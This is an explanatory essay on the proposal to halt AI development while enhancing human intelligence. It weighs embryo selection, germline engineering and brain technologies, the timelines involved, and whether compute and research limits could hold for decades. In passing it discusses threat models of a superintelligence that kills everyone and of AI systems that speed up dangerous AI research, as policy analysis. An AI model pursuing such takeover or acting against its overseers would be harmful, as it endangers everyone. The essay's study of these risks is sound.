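Yudkowsky's message to humanity is to "back off and augment", meaning stop building more capable AI, then make people more intelligent before anyone tries again. He wrote this to correct readers who thought he expected somebody to solve alignment on paper with a clever theory. He thinks today's researchers can't solve it that way or by experimenting on weak systems, so he sees a long halt mainly as a chance to produce better ones.

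*Human intelligence enhancement* means raising people's cognitive ability by genetic, neurological or other means. When someone asked how enhanced people would solve alignment, Yudkowsky replied that they could do it however they liked, and that any group that still needed his hints should wait and enhance themselves further. Some readers objected that AI companies already have this plan, since they also hope to leave alignment to a smarter mind. Another reader saw an important difference, because AI companies have to give good motives to a system that is already capable. Enhancement starts with people, whose motives are familiar, and making them more capable is a problem in biology.

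### The alchemist's mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, one of the online notes to their book, that alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers are not intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to mean much. They compare these researchers to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold, as nuclear physicists now do, ought to feel different from being excited about a recipe, but alchemists could not tell the difference and repeatedly fooled themselves.

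Most scientists make the same mistake less dramatically. They get attached to a theory and give it up only when experiments have contradicted it many times. That is usually harmless, but with a superintelligence it might not be. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want people who would notice when they were rationalising, and who no longer expected an idea to work when it was going to fail. They cite Einstein as an example of what is possible, because he worked out general relativity from very little evidence, decades before satellite clocks confirmed it. They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann could work that way routinely.

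Such people would also start with human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" because even the most intelligent have the same basic social feelings as everyone else. Ordinary people could follow much of an enhanced colleague's reasoning, and they have some experience judging whether someone is kind or only seems to be.

The history of science gives mixed support to the idea that more intelligence would cure self-deception. Isaac Newton, about as brilliant as any scientist has ever been, spent decades on alchemy. Einstein spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Both men could solve problems that defeated everyone else, but neither could reliably tell which of his own ideas would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares need people who are unusually able and also unusually accurate about how likely they are to be right, and an IQ test measures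 only some of the ability.

Researchers could at least test whether enhanced people's confidence is accurate before relying on it. They could ask for probabilities on answers in mathematics or biology, then compare those probabilities with how often the answers were right. A good record would be encouraging, though it might not carry over to alignment, where nobody can look up the answer. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument suggested that if overconfidence is the main problem, better-run organisations might fix much of it without changing people's brains.

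Yudkowsky and Soares currently find enhancement the most promising of several non-AI strategies, but they say it is very uncertain whether it would work. They also don't expect enhanced researchers to solve alignment quickly. They imagine a large number of them working for "a significant number of years or decades".

### How much enhancement is enough?

Psychologists scale IQ scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary, is 15. About one person in 740 scores above 145, three standard deviations above average. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on alignment research, much of it at MIRI, before turning to enhancement. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) sets a goal of having many people who are seven standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion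 would score that high, so probably nobody like this has ever lived.

The target would be an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above the mean. Nobody can test whether such a score means anything, because test designers have no one to calibrate it on. Benson-Tilsen treats IQ as an imperfect measure of the ability to solve hard philosophical problems, and sets the target no higher because doing so would add unnecessary risks.

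Benson-Tilsen responds to the common objection that evolution would already have made people cleverer if that were easy, arguing that evolution optimised for having descendants under conditions that no longer hold. A brain that needs more energy was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce, but it hardly matters now. Natural selection also removes slightly harmful mutations slowly, so everyone still carries many that a deliberate process could avoid.

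### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only one of these methods already on sale. A couple uses in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which typically produces several embryos. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to give a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. This doesn't change any DNA, so the parents can only choose among the genetic combinations that arose by chance.

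The expected gain over picking at random is roughly

gain = *k* × *s*

where *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of the predicted scores among the couple's embryos, and *k* depends on how many there are. The best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, and the best of a hundred only 2.51.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) assumed a spread of 7.5 IQ points among embryos, which in effect means assuming that geneticists would eventually be able to read most of the relevant genes. On that assumption, selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points. They concluded that selection alone would have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. Shulman did this work as a research fellow at MIRI, which announced the paper in *New Paper* (2013).

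Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* extended their analysis and put the limit at 9 IQ points for the best of ten embryos, given the variants that standard DNA chips can measure. With the best score available in 2016, the gain was only about 3 points. Scores have improved a lot since then. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), the company published a model in September 2026 that uses about 7 million variants, and says it would give 7.2 points. The company's larger figure of 14.3 points is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, not the gain parents would get.

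| Embryos to choose from | Gain with Shulman and Bostrom's spread (7.5 points) | Gain with the spread implied by Nucleus's model (about 4.7 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | About 12 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | About 15 |

Even selecting from a thousand embryos, far more than IVF can produce from one couple, would not bring the gain close to Benson-Tilsen's 105 points. But a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. If a million children were 7.2 points above the usual average and varied as much as other people, about 5,900 of them would score over 145, instead of 1,350. Selection could therefore produce several times as many very able researchers, but few or none beyond the present human range.

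The 7.2 points are still a calculation, because Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, and not on children whose parents had used the service. The model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive scores. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* (2025) found that a score from Herasight, another company, explained 16.4% of the variation in a reasoning test. The study also compared 4,642 pairs of siblings. Siblings usually grow up in the same home, so a score that predicts which of the two does better is probably detecting the effects of genes rather than family background. Herasight's score kept about two thirds of its effect in African Americans, so it would help some parents less than others.

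A journal published the Herasight paper in 2026. In a statement printed with an *Editor's Note*, its authors say that other researchers can reproduce the validation methods, but that the recipe for the score is part of a commercial product.

Some geneticists think embryo-screening companies are selling far more than the science supports. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that selection is of limited use for traits that vary continuously, such as IQ, though choosing the embryo with the lowest risk of a disease could reduce that risk considerably. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog said Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. Radar Digital reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine decided in December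 2025 that polygenic embryo screening was not ready for clinics.

Parents also want other things for their children. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how Genomic Prediction and Herasight offer overall measures of which embryo will be healthiest. A couple that picks the healthiest embryo will often pass over the one with the highest predicted IQ, so the real IQ gain would usually be smaller than the one in the table.

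### Writing the genome

To get beyond the natural range, biologists would have to produce combinations of genes that no couple would get by chance. This is germline engineering, and it makes changes that the child's own children can inherit. Benson-Tilsen calls it "the way that will work", and describes three methods:

- Editing a stem cell at many sites with CRISPR, a tool for changing chosen stretches of DNA.
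- Selecting the best chromosomes from several cells and combining them.
- Making eggs and sperm from stem cells, selecting the best, combining them, and repeating the process many times in a dish.

The last method fits many generations of selection into a few months or years, without anyone being born in between. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of five generations might raise IQ by up to 65 points.

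Benson-Tilsen's estimate starts with a score that explains at least a ninth of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between the score and IQ is at least √(1/9), or one third. If biologists made a genome whose score was ten standard deviations above average, the child's expected IQ would rise by a third of that, about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Nucleus reports a score that explains 19% of the variation, for which the same calculation gives about 65 points.

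Both figures assume that the effects keep adding up far outside the range geneticists have observed. Breeders have made chickens about forty standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, which shows that selection can go very far, but the birds have many health problems. One supporter of genetic enhancement replies that breeders accepted those problems to get heavier birds, and that parents could choose differently. He or she concedes that biologists might have to measure each generation before making further changes, because pushing in one direction could eventually overshoot.

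Giving the DNA the right chemical marks is probably harder than editing it. These marks control which genes are active in the embryo. A stem cell's marks differ from those of an egg or sperm, so an embryo made from a stem cell may not develop properly. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported that it had made human eggs from skin cells and fertilised them. Most of the embryos soon stopped growing, and they had abnormal chromosomes.

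The only publicly known gene-edited children are three girls born in China after He Jiankui edited their embryos in 2018. He was trying to protect them from HIV by changing one gene, and he went to prison. Enhancing intelligence would require hundreds of changes to a single cell, each with some chance of going wrong. *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* describes projects that a philanthropic fund might support, but the field is small. One gene-editing entrepreneur complained that a promising project on turning stem cells into embryos could not get $4 million for primate tests.

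### Changing adults

An adult researcher would not have to grow up first, which makes every method that works on adults attractive to people in a hurry.

Adult gene editing would put helpful gene variants into existing brain cells. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editing therapy designed for him alone, which corrected a single mutation in his liver. The brain is much harder to reach than the liver, and raising intelligence would require many edits in billions of cells. Benson-Tilsen adds that many of the relevant genes are active in childhood but not in adults. He optimistically puts the maximum gain at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That could turn a good scientist into an extraordinary one, but nobody has shown that the method would work.

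Brain–computer interfaces use electrodes to read signals from neurons and send signals back. Connecting a brain to a computer might not help much with hard thinking, because programmers don't know what the computer should compute for it. Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about connecting distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, since neurons may learn to use new links to other neurons. A large effect would probably need more than a million connections, though a link between two people might work with about a hundredth as many. Present implants have fewer than ten thousand, and Neuralink's first human implants had 1,024 electrodes. Inserting electrodes kills neurons, often more than they record from, so surgeons can't simply add a thousand times as many.

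Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy on a computer. The copy could think faster, and engineers could try to improve it. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with more than 500 million connections between cells. A human brain is about a million times that volume. Such a map also shows only how the cells are connected. Benson-Tilsen points out that scientists understand fairly well what neurons do in under a second, but know little about the slower changes that learning and sustained thought depend on.

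Biologists might also find signalling molecules that return an adult brain to a childlike ability to learn. Benson-Tilsen lists this as a possibility but hasn't studied it enough to judge.

All these adult methods are hard to test, a problem that germline engineering mostly avoids because geneticists can compare millions of living people to see which variants go with higher IQ. No such data exist for a new brain drug or implant. Trying it on a chimpanzee would show little about how it affects the ability to do philosophy, and trying it on a person could damage their mind. In March 2026 Benson-Tilsen wrote in the discussion under *New cause area* that further reading had not made any adult method look much more feasible to him.

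### Adding up the years

For a method that starts with embryos, the total time covers developing the method, raising and educating the children, and the research they then do.

In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen guesses that germline engineering could be technically ready in 5 to 10 years with roughly $200 million to $1 billion. A commenter there expected much slower progress, because regulators might want one lightly modified generation to reach adulthood in good health before anyone attempted larger changes. The commenter estimated that strongly enhanced adults were about 50 years away, but called this a wild guess.

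Growing up and training take about 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks 15 to 20 might be enough for some people, since von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at around 20. No one knows how long the research would take, so the numbers in that row only illustrate "years or decades".

| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the method | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
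| Growing up and training | 20 years | 22 years | 25 years |
| Research on alignment | 5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| Total | 30 years | 47 years | 80 years |

Even in the fast column, the wait is thirty years, and almost everything has to go right. Governments would have to allow the method as soon as it worked, and enough parents would have to use it at once. A more realistic first group would be small, and might include few people who wanted to work on AI.

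Anyone who thinks that only genetically enhanced people can solve alignment must accept that a halt has to last decades, because a child born next year will certainly not be a trained scientist in ten years. This is the most certain figure in the debate about how long a halt should last, since nobody knows whether alignment needs three years of research or sixty. But if ordinary researchers can solve alignment, or if AI can safely do much of the work, there is no need to wait for enhanced children to grow up.

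ControlAI's twenty-year halt would be too short for this purpose. If the method took five years to develop, the oldest children would be about fifteen when the halt ended. Under Plan A, they would be about five when superintelligence arrived.

A method that worked on adults would remove the longest fixed stage, childhood. If it took 15 years to develop and enhanced researchers needed 5 more to learn the field, they could start after 20 years, a few years earlier than in the fast column and much earlier than in the others. But nobody can give a good reason to expect an adult method in 15 years. AI systems built only for biology, which Yudkowsky was willing to exempt from his moratorium, could speed up the laboratory work on any of these methods, but they would not shorten childhood.

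Benson-Tilsen thinks early work is worthwhile even though AI might arrive first. In *New cause area*, he estimates that having enhanced people in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce the risk of extinction by about a percentage point. A commenter found this only partly convincing because it assumes a good chance that AI still won't have arrived in 40 years. That assumption is much more reasonable if there is a long halt.

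### Would enhanced people be up to the task?

Even a greatly enhanced person would be far less capable than a superintelligence. One critic asked why somebody with an IQ of 200 should be able to control a machine with an IQ of 400, any more than somebody with an IQ of 80 could control a person with an IQ of 200. Supporters reply that enhanced researchers would have to design the machine to have the right goals, rather than control it, and could take decades to do so.

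This reply depends on alignment having principles that hold at any level of intelligence. Mathematicians can prove facts about numbers too large for anyone to write down, because the proofs don't depend on size. If alignment has such principles, someone intelligent enough to find them might safely design a mind much more intelligent than their own. Without them, enhanced researchers would still be guessing, and their first critical try would be nearly as dangerous as anyone else's.

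Governments would also have to decide whether to believe the enhanced group. Ordinary people might not be able to check the group's reasons for calling a design safe, just as they might not be able to check an AI's. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people have much better grounds for trusting another human. That is true when the question is whether the human is honest, but those grounds do less to rule out honest mistakes, which are what worry Yudkowsky and Soares about researchers now.

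### Power and changed values

Very capable people might use their abilities to take power. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a reasonable worry but think it is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives.

Those safeguards fit adults better than children, because a committee can interview a researcher's friends and look at how the researcher has lived, but it can't do this with an embryo. Benson-Tilsen assumes that any method would have to be open to everybody, because restricting it to morally good people would be impractical and unfair. If so, some enhanced people will be selfish or reckless, as some people are now. Society would have to rely on the others to keep them in check, but it could still choose carefully whom to put in charge of building a superintelligence.

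Enhanced humans would at least be easier to keep up with than an AI, because they could not make large numbers of copies of themselves within hours, and each new generation would take about twenty years.

The danger that people's values will change is more serious with brain implants and emulations. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a patient with an electrode in her brain who neglected her obligations because she kept pressing a button that gave her pleasure. The essay still predicts that people with implants would stay closer to their original values than an AI would, because they can observe their own minds and correct problems they notice. It proposes choosing people with long records of helping others and enhancing them in groups, so that no one person's values drift away from the rest of the group's. A commenter suggests also looking for people who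 kept promises that required sacrifice when they had nothing to gain.

The essay concedes that this still means trusting someone to be good. Emulation adds another problem, because engineers would have to fill gaps in the scan by trial and error until the copy seemed to work. Benson-Tilsen warns that the parts of the brain most involved in motivation vary more in structure and would be harder to model, so a copy could have a person's intelligence without quite having their values.

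### Could enhancement bring dangerous AI closer?

Enhanced people could choose to work on AI. Benson-Tilsen himself has written the most thorough case against the plan. The danger is greatest in theoretical research, because more intelligence would help most there and it is the hardest kind of work to regulate. Inspectors can find the chips for a huge training run, but a theorist with a new idea needs only a computer and a few capable colleagues.

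Alignment might benefit less than AI capabilities. Progress in capabilities comes from many people trying many things at once, and one success often leads to more. In alignment, researchers have to master a long list of reasons why earlier ideas fail before they can add anything, and they also need patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in their own work. Regulation may benefit least, because legislators need new ideas less than they need time to be persuaded.

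Benson-Tilsen compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A commenter observed that millions of people already have very high IQs and almost none of them work on the risk from AI, so intelligence may have little to do with recognising what matters most.

This objection is a particular problem for a halt, which would have to last until the new generation finished the alignment work. Before then, thousands of brilliant young theorists from that same generation could find better training methods, which would make limits on training compute less effective.

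Brain technology could also help AI developers directly. If engineers learned to connect a brain to a computer that thought usefully alongside it, the computer might be dangerous on its own. Benson-Tilsen thinks even a partly successful emulation could be a major advance toward AGI. Genetic methods do not carry this risk, which is a good reason to prefer them despite the wait.

Benson-Tilsen still thinks enhancement would help overall. His shortest argument, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), is a *reversal test*, a way of checking whether people favour the present state of affairs only because they are used to it. He says that making many people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level of human intelligence were exactly the best one for avoiding extinction. He concludes that raising it would probably reduce the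 risk.

He says this is not a proof, and both steps can be challenged. Some people would answer yes to the first question, because AI would advance more slowly with fewer brilliant engineers, which is what supporters of a halt want. On the second, Benson-Tilsen himself notes that schools, laws and regulators have adapted to people as they are. A sudden change in either direction could therefore do harm even if the present level is not otherwise ideal.

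He also has more specific reasons for optimism. A beneficial AI is harder to build than a deadly one, so extra insight may matter more to the people trying to build a beneficial one. More capable scientists could cure diseases and create wealth without AGI, which would weaken the main argument for building it. And an AI researcher can dismiss warnings from people who know less about AI, but would find it harder to ignore many people who plainly understood it better. None of this shows which effect would be larger, but it does suggest putting strict controls on AI research in place before the first enhanced generation grows up.

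### Children with a purpose

An embryo can't consent to any of this. Parents already make choices that shape a child for life, but most don't choose the child's abilities. Mistakes in germline engineering could also pass to later generations.

Many critics object to selecting embryos for intelligence at all. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is 'eugenics'*, calls such a service sinister. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, thinks these companies push parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that some families are already buying a possible advantage that others can't afford. The objections have also reached mainstream news. CBS News covered Nucleus in December in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026).

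One commenter on *New cause area* pointed out that inventors do not control how governments use their inventions. If one country embraced enhancement and its neighbour banned it, the first might come to see the second as inferior, and such attitudes have tended to end badly in the past. Another commenter expected dictatorships to impose traits that suited them.

Benson-Tilsen wants parents to make these decisions freely, with cheap access for everyone and no government telling people what kind of child to have. He opposes eugenics, and argues that the same technology would spare many children serious disease. He also insists that parents must never be pressured for the sake of saving humanity. But a plan that depends on having many extraordinary researchers by a certain date would create that pressure, especially if a halt were close to breaking down. The children would also have no obligation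 to work on alignment.

Public support would be hard to win. Benson-Tilsen's rough summary of opinion is that about 45% of people accept such methods for preventing disease and about 30% for raising intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's main demand, to stop AI development, does not depend on winning that support. They write that people who oppose enhancement can still join them, and that everyone can argue afterwards about whether governments should subsidise enhancement or ban it.

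## Could a halt be kept up for decades?

Waiting for genetically enhanced researchers would take about thirty years even if almost everything went right, and governments would have to enforce the halt throughout. Small yearly risks add up. An agreement with a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year has about a 74% chance of lasting thirty years. That chance falls to about 55% if the yearly risk is 2%, and to about 21% if it is 5%.

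Nobody knows the yearly risk that a halt would fail. Plan A estimates its own risk of failure within ten years at 48%. At that average rate, an agreement would have a 14% chance of lasting thirty years. If the risk stayed at the lower level that Plan A's figures imply after year five, the chance would be about 25%. A halt would differ from Plan A in many ways, but a 75% chance of lasting thirty years would require a yearly risk of about 1%.

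These sums also assume that enforcement is no harder in the thirtieth year than in the first. It would probably get harder, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

### How quickly a limit on chips wears out

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. That is the average for 2012 to 2023, and some single advances brought much larger reductions. They credit the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, with a 7.2-fold reduction, equal to almost two years of average progress.

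The largest cluster that their draft treaty would leave unmonitored has the power of sixteen H100 chips. Running at half speed for a year, it performs about 5 × 10^23 operations. Take 5 × 10^26 as the size of the largest training runs of 2025. The small cluster then falls short by a factor of a thousand. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the gap closes after

years = log(1,000) / log(*r*)

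| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until the small cluster catches up |
|---|---|
| 60-fold | Under 2 |
| 10-fold | 3 |
| 3-fold | About 6 |
| 1.2-fold | 38 |
| 1.1-fold | 72 |

At the rate of algorithmic progress given in the draft treaty, a limit on chips alone would lose most of its effect in about six years. For the limit to last thirty years, the computing power needed to reach a given capability would have to fall by less than about 1.26-fold a year. That is about a fifth of the historical rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

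People already use frontier models of 2025, so matching one would not be a disaster in itself. A dangerous model might need far more compute. If it needed a hundred times as much as the largest run of 2025, threefold progress would take ten and a half years to close the gap, which is a useful delay but much less than thirty years.

This calculation leaves out memory. While training a model, a cluster has to hold the model and several times as much working data. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total. The weights of the largest open models take up around 1 terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A cluster that could perform enough operations might therefore still have too little memory to train a model of that size, and Barnett suggests that governments could limit memory as well. That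 would help only until researchers learned to fit the same capability into smaller models.

The formula also assumes that progress is smooth. Steady threefold progress would at least give governments plenty of warning that the limit was becoming less effective, but another advance as large as the transformer might give them none.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year. To keep up with threefold progress a year, they would have to cut it from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. After that, the limit would have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether governments could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

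### How fast are methods improving?

Threefold now looks like a low estimate. Barnett cites figures from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The highest comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher found the models that had reached it with the least training compute, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2-fold and 200-fold.

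A commenter objected that the method isn't reliable because its results range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, depending on the score chosen. Scher replied that he wasn't confident in any particular number, only that the old one was too low, and the commenter agreed that it was. Anson Ho reached a similar view in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. His best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

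At 10-fold, the small cluster catches up in three years. But all these estimates describe a world in which companies keep training larger models, and there are two reasons to expect slower progress under a halt.

Much of the recent reduction in training compute comes from better training data, which large models can supply to small ones. In an early example, DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. During a halt, nobody would be training larger models, so this method could quickly bring small models up to the level of the best existing ones but would do much less to take them further.

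The other reason is that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Ho describes experiments comparing a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Extending that trend to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the group that ran the experiments, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to improvements of this kind. Most of the other improvements were small, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

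If that is right, a lot of apparent progress in methods was a by-product of building bigger computers, and a cap on compute would slow that progress. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the trend is untested over the five further powers of ten it covers. It also can't explain why models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

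In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This faster rate doesn't apply here because it measures the cost of running a finished model on test questions, and the formula needs the compute used to train one. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also bring prices down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes and found that prices for a given benchmark performance had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, with better methods accounting for about 3-fold.

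Nobody can say whether a limit on chips alone would last two years or ten, but none of the estimates in use is as long as thirty years.

### Limiting research as well as chips

Researchers need chips for their experiments, but a halt on large training runs could still leave them enough to develop many better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing the original researchers had used to develop 36 methods found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half the methods would have been possible on eight H100s, which is half the size of the cluster that MIRI's draft leaves alone. Nine needed almost no computation, only access to enough chips to try the method out.

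The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 operations in total. Sixteen H100s running at half speed could perform that many in under an hour.

Barnett counted only the published experiments, but researchers also use compute on ideas that fail, and they have to check that a promising method still works in a large model. The compute used in experiments behind new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend a typical experiment would need around a thousand H100s by 2028. Limits on chips would therefore slow future research more than they would have slowed past research. But researchers who were short of chips would look for methods that need few of them, and a breakthrough in such methods would do the most damage to a halt.

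Barnett concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. This is MIRI's main reason for including such restrictions, the most unpopular part of its treaty. They are meant to slow the improvement of methods, which would move the world from the upper rows of the table to the lower ones. If methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, the restrictions would have to prevent about four fifths of that progress to protect a thirty-year halt, or nine tenths if the true rate is tenfold.

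Yudkowsky and Soares think law and social pressure could slow research dramatically. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that most scientists don't want to break the law, and that anyone who broke it would have to work without funding, respectable colleagues or journals. These restrictions seem likely to prevent much of the progress, because the field has relied on open publication and enormous salaries. Whether they would prevent four fifths of it is a guess, and no other science offers a close comparison.

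American courts might object to restrictions on AI research before researchers did. In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act, the nuclear secrecy law that MIRI cites as a precedent, to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case before a higher court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of the treaty, Scher (2025) said the question was still unsettled. The government also treated strong cryptography as a munition for years, but largely gave up in the 1990s, after programmers around the world had learned to write it. Knowledge about AI methods is already at least as widespread as knowledge about cryptography was then.

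Scher said one of the plan's weak points was checking whether other countries comply with a research ban. Inspectors can count chips, but they have to rely on interviews, employment records, intelligence and whistleblowers to find out what scientists are thinking about. He hoped these together would be enough, but said he wasn't sure.

Leaked methods would weaken a halt for longer than missed chips would. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so if governments watch the factories, a stock of chips they missed at the start will matter less as it ages. But a method stays useful forever once people know it, and Barnett classes progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse. Every leak during a long halt would therefore permanently shorten the time left.

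Some leaks of dangerous knowledge could come from safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people who study existing language models closely would learn how to build far more efficient ones long before they learned how to align them. A halt is meant to let researchers do this kind of work, but the longer and more successfully they did it, the more they would have to keep secret.

### When AI can do the research

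MIRI's 2025 draft lets people keep using existing models, because at the time none seemed able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models now help with AI research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very-high-effort pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Epoch AI takes this increase as a sign that AI was speeding them up.

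Restrictions on research are designed for people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers. Officials could interview all of them. But an AI that could do the same work would run in as many copies as the available chips allowed, and any copy might discover an advance as important as the transformer.

Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build one that could cause a catastrophe directly. Once such a model exists, governments have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. That is a much larger task, because training a frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few can run it. Deleting the model would not solve this, because its weights are a file and no country could prove to another that every copy was gone.

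Whether today's models have crossed that line is a matter of judgement. In August 2026 Barnett still assumed that people could safely keep using existing models during a halt. Helping an engineer write code faster is far from replacing the engineer, but there are no agreed tests for where the danger begins. Barnett thinks governments may recognise the threshold only after passing it.

If the line has been crossed, or soon will be, a halt could still work for models whose weights have never left their developers. These run mostly in large data centres, where inspectors could insist on approved models or block requests for banned research. Openly released models are harder to control, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public. Their draft limits only how much further anyone may train them. How long a halt can last therefore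 depends partly on which models companies release before it starts.

### What earlier agreements managed

Agreements to restrain a technology can last for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. Arms-control experts usually regard this as a success, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty and North Korea left it to build its own. Four such exceptions would be too many for a halt to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by a non-member as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war.

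The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 is a worse precedent. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of the countries that proposed it, ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Western governments learned how large the programme was from a scientist who defected in 1989. This supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers, but one took about fifteen years to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, has done better. Its members declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

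MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have. The great powers scrapped dozens of large warships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and by 1937 the naval race had resumed. The treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles lasted longer, from 1987 to 2019, although it was meant to last indefinitely.

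The ban on human cloning is closer to a ban on research. Many countries outlawed cloning people soon after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed case. Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so the ban has held for nearly thirty years even as human cloning became easier. Still, almost nobody has much to gain from cloning a person. The rules on editing embryos failed in 2018, when one scientist ignored them.

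Scientific moratoriums intended to be short have often stayed short. Biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar the next year. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and lifted the pause three years later. In both cases the researchers wanted to continue and had a fairly clear idea of what precautions would allow them to.

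Money makes AI harder to restrain than any of these. In his talk, Scher compared AI with CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals that countries agreed in 1987 to phase out. The market for CFCs was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference because it compares sales with the value of a company, but the difference would be very large on any measure. CFCs were also easier to give up because companies had substitutes for them, which don't exist for more capable AI.

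Scher sees one important way in which a halt would be easier to keep than a nuclear treaty. A country that cheats on a nuclear treaty gets a weapon it can control, but if MIRI is right about alignment, a country that cheats on a halt gets a superintelligence that kills everyone, including its own citizens. Governments that believed this would have little reason to cheat, but they would all have to keep believing it through thirty years of new leaders and reported progress on alignment. The better the research went, the more tempting it would be for someone to decide that the problem was solved.

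On this record, a treaty might well stay in force for thirty years, but it is much less likely to go that long without a serious violation. MIRI's plan depends on detecting violations early and stopping them, by force if necessary. The Soviet weapons programme shows how badly that can fail when nobody is allowed to inspect.

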